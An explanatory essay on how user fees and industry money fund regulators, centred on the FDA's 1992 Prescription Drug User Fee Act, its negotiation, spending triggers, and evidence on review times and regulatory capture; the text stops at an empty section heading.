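# User Fees and Industry Funding of Regulators, from the FDA to Frontier AI Evaluation

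## How regulators are paid and what industry money may change

A user fee is a charge that a firm or a person pays a public body for a service or a decision. Since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies have paid such fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new medicines before they can be sold. Banks, nuclear plants and stock exchanges also help fund the agencies that oversee them, and since 2023 legislators have proposed, and in some places enacted, charges on companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In *User Fee Programs*, a draft study for a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, Lietzan (2023) put user-fee income across the whole US government at $571.6 billion in fiscal year 2022, more than three times the figure twenty years earlier. That total includes postage stamps and park tickets as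 well as regulatory fees.

Some people argue that industry money helps a regulator last, because firms that need its work will defend its funding. Others argue that a regulator that depends on the firms it oversees will eventually favour them. Both may be true of the same agency. Firms defend an agency because they want something from it, and an agency that relies on their support has a reason to give them what they want.

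### Four ways to pay for oversight

An appropriation is money that a legislature grants an agency, usually for one year. In the United States, Congress sets the amount and can cut it at the next vote. Taxpayers get the same protection as the rest of the public, and no firm gains a claim to a particular service.

A user fee is a charge a firm pays when it asks an agency for something. Makers of cars and engines pay the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to certify that their engines meet emission standards, and the EPA withholds the certificate until they pay. This example comes from *Federal User Fees* (2015), a study of ten such charges by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress. Congress sets some fees in statute, such as the EPA's pesticide fee, and agencies set others by regulation, such as the engine fee. In return for its fee the firm gets a decision,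 which may go against it. The agency loses income if fewer firms apply, or if Congress lets the fee law expire or withholds the money. Engine fees went into a special fund, and EPA officials told GAO that Congress had appropriated nothing from it for the certification programme. By the end of fiscal 2014 the fund, which also held some other fees, had an unspent balance of $370 million.

An assessment, or levy, falls on every firm under supervision, whether or not the firm asks for anything. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, bills them twice a year, partly according to their assets. The Comptroller decides how much to collect. In return, a bank gets the right to operate and benefits from the public confidence that supervision brings. Congress can still control the spending of an agency funded by assessments. As of 2015, the Nuclear Regulatory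 Commission (NRC) had to recover about 90 per cent of its budget from the firms it licenses, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to match its budget with a charge on securities trades, but Congress decided what each could spend. In earlier years the SEC had collected more than its budget, and by the end of fiscal 2014 it had $6.6 billion that it could not spend without another vote by Congress.

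American officials often call both kinds of charge user fees, but a firm can lower its bill for a true user fee by asking the regulator for less, which it cannot do with an assessment. In 2015 the FDA's drug fee combined the two, with a charge for each application and annual charges on factories and on products already for sale. FDA officials told GAO that the annual charges gave them steadier income.

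A company pays its private auditor directly, with no government body collecting the money. Law or investors require the company to have its accounts checked, and the company picks an accounting firm, negotiates the price and gets a signed opinion to show investors. It can also hire a different firm the next year, so the company being audited can itself cut the auditor's income.

### The official case for charging

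The usual justification for fees is that whoever benefits should pay. GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2008), a design guide for Congress, works through a hypothetical programme that gives 60 per cent of its benefit to the public and 40 per cent to three users. Taxes cover 60 per cent of the cost, and the users pay 8, 12 and 20 per cent according to what each costs to serve. Fees also affect demand. If the charge for a drug application is too low, companies are encouraged to overuse the FDA's time, and if it is too high, it may discourage new drugs. The split between public and private benefit is hard to make in practice. Meat inspection, one of the guide's examples, prevents disease and also helps the companies, which can advertise it, but nobody can readily say in what proportion.

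The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-25 Revised* (2017), which sets the executive branch's rule, favours charging more strongly. When an identifiable recipient gets a special benefit, such as a licence to carry on a business, the agency should recover the full cost from that recipient, including a share of its spending on enforcement and standards. If the public gains only as a by-product of the service, the agency need not assign any of the cost to taxpayers. No charge applies when the beneficiary is hard to identify and the service mainly helps the public. The classification could change who pays for drug review. GAO's guide treats it as a shared benefit that taxes and fees should both support, but a strict reader of the circular could call public protection a by-product of the licence and bill the companies for the full cost.

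Under the circular, fees go to the Treasury unless a statute provides otherwise, and an agency that keeps its fees should normally spend them within limits that Congress sets each year. The independent regulators that GAO interviewed for its 2015 study did not follow the circular as a matter of practice. The circular's reasons for charging fees are fairness and thrift, but Lietzan notes that many people now favour fees because they give regulators more to spend.

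### Support and insulation

Clientele support or insulation may protect an agency's budget. Clientele support is the defence of an agency by groups that benefit from its work, such as companies that lobby against a cut. Insulation is income that does not depend on the yearly budget vote. The OCC is insulated because, by statute, its assessments are not appropriated money, so they would continue through a year of deep budget cuts even without bankers' support.

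Congress must renew the FDA's drug fee law every five years, and the fees pass through the yearly appropriation. The law also contains a trigger, a clause that stops an agency collecting or spending fees if its appropriation falls below a floor. Congress uses such clauses to reassure payers that their money will add to tax funding and not replace it. In a study of 27 agencies between fiscal 1991 and 1996, GAO found that rising fees sometimes appeared to have replaced appropriations. The trigger also gives drug companies a stake in the tax-funded part of the budget, since a deep enough cut there would halt the fees too.

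Income that continues when appropriations lapse is therefore evidence only of insulation. Clientele support would be evident if payers worked on the agency's behalf and Congress then dropped or reversed a cut. The strongest evidence would be payers defending work that they neither fund nor need. Routine renewals of a fee law are weaker evidence, because members of Congress have their own interests in the arrangement. The Congressional Research Service (2019) observed that moving fee-funded programmes to annual appropriations would probably shift responsibilities between the committees that write agencies' governing laws and the committees that approve their funding.

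How much a firm supports funding its regulator depends on what the agency does to the firm. An approval regulator, of which the FDA is the standard example, must give a firm permission before it can sell a product. A company with a finished drug earns nothing from it in the American market until the FDA approves it, so the company has good reason to want more reviewers. Lietzan points out that review benefits the applicant only because the law bars it from selling the drug without review.

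A supervisory regulator inspects or polices firms already in business, as the OCC does with banks. More examiners mean more questions for the bank. The bank gains from public trust in supervised banks, but so do its competitors, and it would gain even if it hadn't lobbied for the OCC. On this reasoning, approval regulators should win support more easily from the firms they regulate. Some regulators do both kinds of work, since the OCC also charters new banks and the NRC both licenses and inspects.

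### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator persistently favors the interests of the firms it regulates over the public's. The idea comes mainly from the economist George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it. In the article's opening lines, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018), Stigler allowed that regulation may be thrust upon an industry, but held that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit.

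That is a very strong claim, and an anniversary essay at ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman has offered a milder version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour established firms. For instance, the cost of proving a drug safe and effective burdens a small innovator more than a large company.

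Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to a 2013 volume on preventing capture, treat capture as a matter of degree. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss that industry influence causes, and η the least net benefit that would justify having the regulation. Without undue influence, the regulation is worth having if B − K ≥ η. Capture is weak if the regulation is still worth having after the loss, so that B − K − C ≥ η, and strong if B − K − C < η. Suppose the benefits are 100, the costs 40 and η zero. A loss of 20 is then weak capture, because the programme is still worth 40, while a loss of 70 is strong capture, because the programme does net harm. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, and they think only strong capture can justify abolishing a regulatory regime.

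In corrosive capture, firms press a regulator to do less. Moss and Carpenter think this is now probably more common than the older pattern, in which incumbents use rules to keep rivals out. In cultural capture, officials absorb the industry's outlook until they sincerely believe that advancing its agenda serves the public.

### Where the money could act

The most obvious way industry money could influence a regulator is through the payer's ability to leave. American banks can choose between a national charter, which puts them under the OCC, and a state charter, which puts them under other supervisors. OCC officials told GAO that a contingency reserve helped protect their independence because it would steady their revenue if a bank moved. Evidence that the threat of leaving works would include examiners softening after a large bank left or threatened to, or banks switching charters just before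 a penalty. A private auditor's client can leave every year, while a drug company that wants to sell in the United States has no other agency to turn to.

Fees could also influence a regulator through its staff. Because fees pay their salaries, employees may worry about whether the fees will be renewed, and regular meetings with companies may lead them to adopt the industry's outlook. Moss and Carpenter consider unspoken bargains, made through campaign contributions or the prospect of a later industry job, more typical than buying decisions outright. Matching officials' career records to their individual decisions could reveal whether those who later joined the industry had favored it. But officials also leave tax-funded agencies for industry, so attributing any such favoritism to fees would require comparing units with different sources of money, or the years before and after the fees began.

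Changes in an agency's choice of tasks are easier to observe, because they would show up in budgets and staff hours. They can happen even when every decision remains sound. According to the 2008 guide, FDA officials told GAO that the spending floor for drug review left less for other work, including generic drug reviews and factory inspections. Payers may also ask for a say. When the government considered user fees for air traffic services, some airspace users invoked the principle "user pays, user says". GAO warned that when payers and Congress want different things, the agency may feel more pressure to satisfy the payers, particularly if the fee is voluntary.

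The FDA's tobacco programme suggests that dependence on industry money is not enough by itself to make a regulator favour industry. Manufacturers and importers supply the programme's entire budget, part of which pays to educate the public about the dangers of their products. The companies have little to withhold, because Congress fixed the total in statute and the fees do not buy them faster service.

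Drug companies openly negotiate for faster reviews. FDA officials told GAO in 2015 that their commitments to industry cover the steps and timing of a review, but not its result. Lietzan calls the idea that companies buy faster review a "fiction", since the statute already requires a decision within 180 days and the negotiated goal for most applications is ten months. Quicker decisions could come simply from having more reviewers. It would suggest harm if hurried decisions, such as those made just before a deadline, later turned out worse than comparable unhurried ones.

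Neither the number of approvals nor the approval rate is enough to show whether industry money has lowered an agency's standards. Suppose an agency approves 60 per cent of the applications it decides and, with new staff, goes from 40 decisions a year to 80. Approvals double from 24 to 48 with no change in standards. The approval rate might rise because companies get better advice and send in stronger applications, or because patients and legislators press for access. It might stay flat while standards fall, if the applications got worse.

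In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2013) point out that a correlation between an agency's decisions and an industry's wishes may reflect ordinary representation or a real overlap between public and private interests. Their volume discusses the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to widen the broadcast band, which scholars had long considered a classic case of capture. The decision benefited incumbent stations, but as far as the evidence shows, they had not pressed for it improperly, and listeners and manufacturers also supported it. When an issue is complex, a regulator may also need information that only the firms have, and its decisions may look friendly to industry even when it is doing its best for the public.

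A sound test of whether fees change approval decisions would compare applications of similar strength, either before and after the fees began or between companies that pay and companies that don't, and then track the approved products for later harm. In the United States, drugs for rare diseases are exempt from the application fee, so they could be compared with drugs whose makers pay it. The comparison is imperfect because a reviewer may have good medical reasons to accept weaker evidence for a disease that has no other treatment.

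## 1992: why drug companies agreed to pay the FDA

Drug companies fought plans to charge them for FDA review from the 1950s into the late 1980s, and for most of that time the FDA opposed the plans too. *PDUFA Lays the Foundation* is an account from inside the agency by Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug centre, and Suzanne Junod, who worked on its history. In 1951 Congress urged agencies to charge enough for licences and permits to cover their costs, and White House budget officials spent much of the next thirty years trying to get the FDA to comply. The agency repeatedly answered that Congress had passed the 1938 drug law to protect consumers, so the public should pay for review. In the 1960s budget officials considered cutting the FDA's appropriation by the sum they thought it should collect in fees, roughly a third of its 1967 budget. The cabinet secretary over the agency replied that fees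 would amount to "a highly regressive tax on food and drugs".

In 1983 the FDA studied user fees in more detail than ever before and again decided against them. Its analysts accepted that drug reviews met the legal tests for a fee, since a firm could not sell a drug without a review, but its leaders held that an approval's commercial value was slight compared with the protection of the public. Robert Temple, a senior official in the drug centre, later disagreed and compared an approval's value to a patent's. The 1983 study also warned that a fund financed by fees would make the agency "very dependent on the collection of these user charges for its very existence". It predicted that companies would "exert more influence over the NDA process once they are paying substantially for it". An NDA, or new drug application, is the file a company submits to get a medicine approved.

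Two years later the FDA proposed the fees itself. Federal deficits had grown, and from 1985 the Reagan administration wrote user fees into each year's FDA budget to spend less tax money on the agency. Frank Young, then the commissioner, recalled "a moment of desperation". Firms called the proposed fee a tax on innovation. Their trade association, the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association (PMA), also complained that the money would go toward the federal debt without improving drug review. In a study reported in Pink Sheet's *User Fees Offer Little Help to FDA Due to Appropriations Ceilings*, the PMA argued that fees would probably not raise the FDA's total funding because Congress had capped its own spending.

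The yearly budget process bore out the association's worry. The White House would request an FDA budget that counted fees Congress had never authorised, Congress would refuse the fees, and appropriators would have to fill the gap with tax money. More than once the FDA warned its staff by letter of possible layoffs. The House Appropriations Committee called the fees "fictitious" in its report on the fiscal 1992 bill, according to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet. For fiscal 1993 the first Bush administration proposed a budget of $791 million, including $200 million from fees on drugs, devices, animal drugs and foods, Pink Sheet reported. Under such a plan, companies would have paid $200 million without the agency growing.

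### Slow reviews

FDA reviews were getting slower. Critics had complained for years of a "drug lag", in which patients in other countries got new medicines before Americans did. In 1992 the FDA said its reviews took an average of 20 months for an ordinary drug and about a year for an important one, although the law allowed only 180 days. BioWorld, a biotechnology newsletter, cited an estimate that without more funding, the pending biotech applications alone could take up to 13 years to clear.

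Staff shortages were only part of the problem. Woodcock and Junod describe a review process that nobody managed. A division might set an application aside for months while it waited for another group, and companies struggled to find out where their applications stood. Companies also caused delays by submitting unfinished applications to start the review clock, with blank pages for studies still under way, and then adding evidence for entirely new uses. One official recalled that an application filed this way could easily take six or seven years. Some FDA drug officials thought claims of a lag were exaggerated.

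In the early 1960s, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in Europe and Canada. After that, FDA staff believed that the public rewarded them for holding drugs back, which gave the agency a reason to be cautious. The AIDS epidemic weakened that belief. Protesters pretended to be dead outside FDA headquarters, and patients with no other treatment said they would accept more risk. Faster approval came to look like a way to protect public health, which made it easier for Democrats in Congress to support a deal with the industry.

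### The talks of 1992

*Funding the FDA* (O'Leary, 2013) attributes the deal to industry's frustration with reviews after Congress had shown that it would not pay for a large improvement. Woodcock and Junod report that participants gave much of the credit to Gerald Mossinghoff, the president of the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, who had come from the Patent Office, which ran entirely on application fees. The association set four conditions. Fees had to add to the FDA's existing appropriation, pay only for the review of drugs and biologics (medicines made from living material, such as vaccines), be reasonable in size, and be part of a long-term commitment to reform the review process. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade body, gives a similar list but omits the first condition. That condition mattered most given the previous seven years, and the association had insisted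 since 1986 that any fee be additional and go solely to faster approval.

David Kessler, FDA commissioner since 1990, accepted the condition. On 7 July 1992 the FDA announced a hiring freeze. Two days later Mossinghoff and the president of the drug company Roche met Kessler at FDA headquarters, and a second industry group came on 15 July. Pink Sheet reported both meetings, along with Kessler's remarks to trade journalists that week. He told them that paying was in a company's interest "if you can get your product through three months earlier", and that the money should go where the payers wanted it spent.

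The application fee was small compared with what the bill's supporters expected drug companies to save. *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992* (1992), an October memo from the Washington law firm Hyman, Phelps & McNamara to its clients, cited an average development cost of $275 million per drug. Supporters believed that faster review could save as much as $65 million of that. Even a tenth of that saving would have been about 28 times the highest application fee in the five-year schedule, $233,000, though companies would also owe annual charges. FDA officials made a similar case, that one month saved on an application was worth more than the fee.

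In August Kessler told a House subcommittee that "the only answer is to provide more reviewers" (Los Angeles Times, 1992). By then two senior Democrats, Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Henry Waxman, had changed their minds and come to see slow review as harmful to patients. Kennedy had feared that fees would make the FDA beholden to industry. Waxman chaired the subcommittee that would write the bill.

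Kessler, Mossinghoff and committee aides settled many of the details over a few days in September, and Pink Sheet followed the drafts. The PMA wanted the law itself to state how much faster the FDA would approve new drugs with the extra money, but the bill only referred to goals that the FDA would set out in a letter. The PMA also asked to pay the application fee in three instalments and got two. Executives from Upjohn and Genentech urged Congress not to let the FDA spend fees on "infrastructure", but the draft allowed spending on computers, leases and repairs.

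Makers of generic drugs refused to join the fee program. The FDA spent three weeks trying to persuade them, but their backlog had shrunk under a new office director, and they saw little to gain. Both generic and brand-name makers needed the FDA's permission to sell, but only the brand-name makers faced waits long enough to justify the fees. This suggests that firms support an approval regulator's budget when they want faster decisions, and that needing a licence is not enough. Makers of non-prescription drugs offered to take part, but Congress left them out except for applications to switch a drug from prescription to over-the-counter sale.

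At a Senate hearing reported by Pink Sheet, Senator David Durenberger worried that the goals for drug review would pull resources away from the FDA's other programmes, including medical devices. Mossinghoff agreed that Congress would have to watch how the agency met the goals. Both chambers passed the bill in early October. President George H. W. Bush, who had promised no new taxes, waited until 29 October to sign it, five days before he lost the election.

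### Three fees and what they could pay for

Congress wrote the bargain into law in 1992 as the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, Title I of *Public Law 102-571*. The act set three fees, each meant to raise a third of the money. A company paid once for each application, yearly for each factory that made a covered drug, and yearly for each covered product on sale. Companies paid half the application fee for applications that needed no new clinical data and for requests, supported by clinical data, to change an approved drug.

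| Fiscal year | Full application | Each factory, yearly | Each product, yearly | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | $100,000 | $60,000 | $6,000 | $36 million |
| 1994 | $150,000 | $88,000 | $9,000 | $54 million |
| 1995 | $208,000 | $126,000 | $12,500 | $75 million |
| 1996 | $217,000 | $131,000 | $13,000 | $78 million |
| 1997 | $233,000 | $138,000 | $14,000 | $84 million |

The five totals add up to $327 million. Dividing the expected income by the rates shows that Congress expected roughly 120 full application fees a year, plus annual charges on 200 factories and 2,000 products. The annual charges steadied the FDA's income and kept application fees down. The agency had estimated in 1991 that it would need about $760,000 per filing to cover the whole cost of review from original applications alone.

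The factory and product charges worked more like assessments, which raised a legal concern. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1974 that agencies could charge an identifiable recipient for a special benefit but could not bill a whole industry when only some firms had received one. The House Ways and Means Committee, which handles tax legislation, feared that an annual charge on factories might count as a tax. Congress therefore limited both annual charges to companies that had an application, or a request to change an approved drug, pending after 1 September 1992. Hyman, Phelps & McNamara pointed out that even a request for a minor manufacturing change would qualify. A company could avoid the charges only by having neither pending, which is hard for a firm with drugs on the market.

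The act lowered fees for some companies. They stopped paying annual fees on a product once it faced generic competition. A firm with fewer than 500 employees and nothing yet on sale paid half the application fee, due a year later than usual. The FDA also had to waive or reduce fees when it found that public health required it, or that a fee would be a significant barrier to innovation for a firm of limited means. The act did not exempt rare-disease drugs outright, but the FDA promised to consider both grounds for them, according to the House committee's report.

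Congress restricted how the FDA could spend the fees even more tightly than how it could charge them. The agency could use the money to review applications, write decision letters, inspect factories in connection with a pending application, license biologics plants, release batches of biologics, and monitor research connected with a review. It could also pay for the staff, advisory committees, computers and buildings needed for this work. An early draft would have allowed some fee income to go to enforcement, but the final act excluded that, along with monitoring side effects after a drug went on sale, policing advertisements, and reviewing generics. The FDA therefore had to use tax money to monitor the drugs that fees helped bring to market. Congress first loosened the restriction on this monitoring in 2002.

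### Goal dates and the five-year expiry

The act mentions the review goals in its opening findings, not in its operative rules. The findings dedicate the fees to the goals in two letters that Kessler sent to the committee chairmen on 14 and 21 September 1992. Those letters were the first version of what people now call the commitment letter. The FDA later listed 29 goals from them. The first was to set up a working group with industry, and others concerned computer systems and the backlog. The most important goals limited review times to six months for a priority application (a drug that promised a significant improvement in treatment) and twelve months for a standard one.

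A goal date commits the FDA to act on an application by that date. If a company files a standard application on 1 March and the goal is twelve months, the FDA should send an action letter by the following 1 March that either approves the drug or lists the specific deficiencies preventing approval. Either letter meets the goal. If the FDA sends no letter by then, it has missed its goal, and the company still cannot sell the drug. According to the 1983 study, officials in the FDA's device centre said that for some of their filings, no response within a set period amounted to approval, but drug companies got no such rule in 1992.

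Companies owed half the application fee on filing and the other half thirty days after the FDA's action letter. The FDA earned the same amount whether it approved or rejected the drug, but the second payment gave it a small financial reason to finish the review. The act did not refund fees when the agency was late. The FDA returned half of the first payment if it refused to accept an application for review, and a company whose drug it had rejected could resubmit without paying the application fee again.

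FDA negotiators also guarded against missing the early targets. When the PMA pressed for detailed goals for each of the first four years, they refused to set any before consulting the agency's reviewers. The FDA negotiators then chose a first-year goal that the agency had already met the year before. Industry's negotiators had never asked about the agency's current performance. The FDA side also resisted pressure to hold individual reviewers accountable for deadlines, arguing that reviewers would have to retrain and work faster for no extra pay.

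The companies had leverage over the FDA because the fee provisions lapsed after 1 October 1997. The FDA planned to hire 600 people by then and could not keep paying them from fees unless Congress renewed the provisions. A company had little hope of winning a lawsuit over a missed goal, but its trade association could refuse to support renewal. Companies had no such leverage under the old 180-day rule, which the FDA routinely broke.

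Congress was late with the first renewal. FDA (1997) told companies on 1 October that it would keep collecting fees at the old rates, and working to the old goals, under a stopgap spending law due to expire on 23 October. Later FDA negotiators came to like having the programme expire every five years, because it made both sides review it. The current authority ends on 30 September 2027, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says Congress treats the renewal as "must pass" legislation.

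### The triggers

The expiry protected companies against a slow FDA. The act also imposed three conditions to stop Congress from using the companies' fees in place of tax money.

First, the FDA could charge no fees in any year after 1993 unless its appropriation for salaries and expenses, excluding fees, at least matched the 1992 level after an adjustment. Second, it could collect only the amount Congress set in that year's appropriation act. Third, it could spend fees only on review costs above the adjusted 1992 level. For example, if drug review cost $100 million in 1992 and the adjustment is 10 per cent, the baseline is $110 million. If review now costs $150 million, fees can cover at most $40 million, and taxes must cover the rest.

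Under the first condition, the FDA can spend the fees Congress has allowed only if its appropriation, excluding fees, meets a floor. If the appropriation falls even slightly short, the FDA can spend none of the fees.

Figures from fiscal 1997 show the size of the drop. Congress gave the FDA's salaries and expenses account $907,499,000 that year, of which up to $87,528,000 could come from drug fees. When Congress renewed the act, it made the remaining $819,971,000 of tax money the new base, so that is the floor in 1997 prices.

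| Appropriation without fees | Fees allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $819,971,000 | $87,528,000 | $907,499,000 |
| $819,970,999 | $0 | $819,970,999 |

If Congress appropriated one dollar less than the floor, the FDA would lose $87,528,001, nearly a tenth of its money. Almost all of the loss would fall on drug review, because the fees paid for nothing else. The new floor took effect in fiscal 1998, with an inflation factor that this example leaves out. If Congress made up the shortfall later in the same year, the FDA could still collect the fees at the full rate.

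The FDA could collect fees only if its budget was at least as high as in 1992, after an annual adjustment. Congress could therefore raise the budget for three years and then take the increase away without stopping the fees, although BioWorld told its readers in 1992 that the FDA could not collect fees in a year when its inflation-adjusted budget was cut. The adjustment was the lower of the rise in consumer prices and the rise in total domestic spending that Congress votes each year. If prices had risen 10 per cent and that spending only 4 per cent, the minimum budget would have risen 4 per cent. The rule protected companies if Congress singled out the FDA for cuts, but much less if it held down spending on all domestic agencies.

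### Why firms would lobby for tax money

When the first trigger trips, companies stop paying fees. The trigger gives them a reason to defend the appropriation only if the reviewers are worth more to them than the fees they would save, as the industry had accepted when it made the deal. The first trigger also covers salaries and expenses across the whole agency, so a large enough cut to food inspection could shut off the fee money for drug review. Drug companies therefore have some interest in the funding of work they never use. But no single programme outside drug review has its own minimum funding level, so Congress could move money from one to another without affecting the fees.

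The FDA could not start collecting fees until Congress passed an extra appropriation for fiscal 1993. In February 1993, before the agency had collected any, the new Clinton administration proposed to rewrite the deal. Pink Sheet reported that the plan would have raised $167 million in fiscal 1994 and $1.05 billion over four years, all to reduce the deficit. The FDA, the PMA and the law's congressional sponsors opposed it. According to Pink Sheet's *FDA Supplemental Appropriations Bill to Trigger User Fees*, Waxman, Kennedy and Representative John Dingell persuaded the budget office in March to leave the law alone, and Kessler announced that the administration would carry it out as written, with fees additional to appropriations.

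Mossinghoff and a biotechnology lobbyist then asked a House appropriations subcommittee to release the first $36 million. Companies were lobbying to be charged, which they would not have done in 1985, but they were defending the fees they had agreed to and the faster reviews they expected in return. A letter the PMA sent to Senate appropriators that spring came closer to supporting tax funding. According to Pink Sheet's *FDA's User Fee Collection Authority for 1993 Being Withheld by Senate Appropriations*, the PMA complained that the administration had not increased appropriations and review staff as the law required. The extra appropriation became law on 2 July 1993. Three powerful legislators had also defended the deal, so it is hard to say how much the companies' lobbying contributed.

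Woodcock and Junod write that industry later lobbied for larger FDA appropriations as well as for renewal of the fees, partly because critics had begun to say the agency relied too heavily on them. At a 2007 workshop, Frank Young asked a panel of former commissioners whether they would rather have the fee programme or an equal appropriation. All of them preferred the appropriation, including Kessler, who had negotiated the fees and answered "Appropriations, no question".

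The same three conditions still applied in fiscal 2024, but the first had become much weaker. The FDA's *FY 2016 PDUFA Financial Report* gives the minimum appropriation as $1,229,868,763, which is the 1997 base of $819,971,000 multiplied by an inflation factor of 1.499893. Congress appropriated $2,542,625,000 for fiscal 2016. It could have cut more than $1.3 billion, just over half of the FDA's tax funding, before the first condition blocked the fees.

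## 1993–2003: faster reviews and growing dependence on fees

Between fiscal 1993 and 2001, the FDA spent $825 million in drug company fees and $1.3 billion in tax money on reviewing drugs and biologics. It used the fees mainly to hire staff. The review staff grew from about 1,300 full-time posts to about 2,300, according to GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002).

### Approval times and goal dates

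GAO measured approval time from a company's first submission to the FDA's approval, including any months the company spent answering objections. FDA data gave these medians, in months:

| Year of approval | Standard drugs | Priority drugs | Biologics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 27 | 21 | 15 |
| 1995 | 18 | 5 | 32 |
| 1997 | 15 | 6 | 12 |
| 1999 | 14 | 6 | 17 |
| 2001 | 14 | 6 | 22 |

Standard drugs took about half as long to approve in 2001 as in 1993, and priority drugs less than a third as long. Approval times for biologics showed no trend, partly because the FDA approved so few each year that a handful of slow cases could move the median.

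Under the first fee law, the FDA aimed to act on 90 per cent of standard applications within twelve months, and it generally met its goals. But a rejection within that time also counted towards the goal. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004) calculated in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that only 14 per cent of the standard drugs from those years had won approval within twelve months. The share of standard approvals that came after a single round of review fell from 54 per cent in 1998 to 37 per cent in 2001. Both the FDA and the industry acknowledged that applications were going through more rounds so that the agency could meet its deadlines. For standard drugs with an ingredient new to the American market, the median approval time rose from 13 months in 1998 to 20 months in 2001.

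The FDA's drug centre met its target dates for 95 to 100 per cent of applications each year from 2015 to 2022, and for 89 per cent in 2023, according to BioCentury's *FDA met 89% of its PDUFA goals in 2023* (2024).

### Separating the fees from the trend

Approval times were already falling before any company paid a fee. The average was 33.6 months in 1979–86 and 28.2 months in 1987–92. Berndt and colleagues used 662 approved drugs to estimate how much faster the decline became. In simplified form their equation is

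ln T = a + b·t + c₁·s₁ + c₂·s₂ + controls

where T is the number of months to approval and t counts years from fiscal 1980. For an application filed under the first fee law, s₁ is the number of years since fees began, and otherwise it is zero. The variable s₂ does the same for the second law. The controls include the drug's priority status, its disease area and the time it spent in development.

Without fees, approval time was estimated to fall by about 1.7 per cent a year. The first fee law added about 7.6 percentage points a year to that decline, and the second added about 3.6. On the old trend alone, approval time would have fallen from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 in 2002. With the fee laws, it fell to 14.2. The laws account for 6.2 months of the 10-month fall, or 62 per cent. They account for 80 per cent of the fall up to 1997, and there was little further improvement under the second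 law.

The method cannot separate the effect of the fee laws from the effects of other changes that began around the same time, such as better management of reviews. The estimates also changed considerably when the economists added measures of how long the FDA had gone without a confirmed commissioner, although the estimated effect of the fee laws grew in most of those versions. One of the four economists, Tomas Philipson, was on leave to the FDA as an adviser to its commissioner during the research.

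Lobbyists for renewal cite a steeper fall in review times. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), in *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process*, says the FDA averaged more than 29 months per review in 1992, compared with a median of 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones today. This compares an average with a median, and a few very slow reviews can raise the average. For drugs in the 1987–92 group, the average was 28.2 months and the median was 23.8. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency physicians, does give a median of 29 months, but for 1987.

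The recent figures look about right. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* reports a median of 11.7 months for novel drugs in 2024. For standard drugs, a fairer comparison would be between 27 months in 1993 and 12 months now. Most of that fall had happened by 1998, when the median was 13 months. The Chamber also attributes the whole change to the fee law, although approval times would have fallen somewhat without it.

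### Does it matter who pays?

Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, asked whether the FDA's review speed depended on the source of its staff funding or only on the amount. Their data covered 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000, 523 of which the FDA had approved. They used duration models, which estimate how an application's chance of approval changes with waiting time. These models include applications without approval, so the result doesn't rest on approved drugs alone.

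The main variable in Carpenter's models was the number of staff in the FDA's drug centre. *Commands and Estimates*, a set of statistical notes behind the article, shows how the models adjusted for the company, the disease and the year of submission. The published result was that every 100 extra staff shortened approval times by 3.3 months. The main versions in the notes range from 1.6 to 6.0 months, depending on the statistical assumptions, and all are statistically significant. Olson (2002), in *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA*, counts 372 more staff in the drug centre in 2000 than in 1992. At 3.3 months per 100, that would shorten approval times by about a year, close to the fall that GAO measured for standard drugs. Because the estimate comes largely from the same years, this isn't an independent check.

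Carpenter also tested whether the fee law had sped up reviews by some route other than hiring. The test held staff numbers constant and added a variable that was zero until 1992 and one afterwards. Among the 701 applications, the staff effect remained and the fee-law effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). Carpenter and colleagues concluded that the amount of funding mattered much more than its source. Mark Fendrick, the study's senior author, said in HealthDay's *Drug Company Fees to FDA Don't Buy Special Treatment* (2003) that they had found "no evidence of preferential treatment".

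Carpenter's test is imprecise. Converted to percentages, its best estimate is that approvals were 14 per cent quicker after 1992 at the same staffing, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 34 per cent quicker to 11 per cent slower. Olson had found a larger effect using yearly averages from 1971 to 1998. After allowing for budgets, staff and the number of applications, she estimated that the fee law cut review times by 34 to 35 per cent, about the largest cut that Carpenter's interval allows. Before 1992, reviews had tended to be slower in years with more staff, and the reverse was true once fees began. She argued that managers now had a reason to hurry, because Congress might not renew the fees if the agency missed its goals.

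Olson had only 28 yearly observations, six of them after 1992, so the study of individual applications is stronger evidence about the effect of staffing. Neither study can separate the effect of industry money from the effects of the deadlines and the five-year expiry, because all three began together. An appropriation with the same deadlines might have worked as well.

Olson found that larger and more experienced firms got faster reviews for drugs approved from 1990 to 1992. For drugs approved from 1993 to 1995, that advantage had disappeared, and only foreign-owned firms still had an edge, which was smaller than before. The fees apparently sped up reviews for companies as a group, without favouring those that paid more.

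Sidney Wolfe of the consumer group Public Citizen told HealthDay he agreed that more staff was good, whoever paid for them. He objected to leaving the agency's work to industry funding because he believed managers were overruling medical officers who opposed approvals. Faster approvals don't show whether he was right, because an agency could speed up by hiring enough people or by asking fewer questions.

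### From 7 per cent to half

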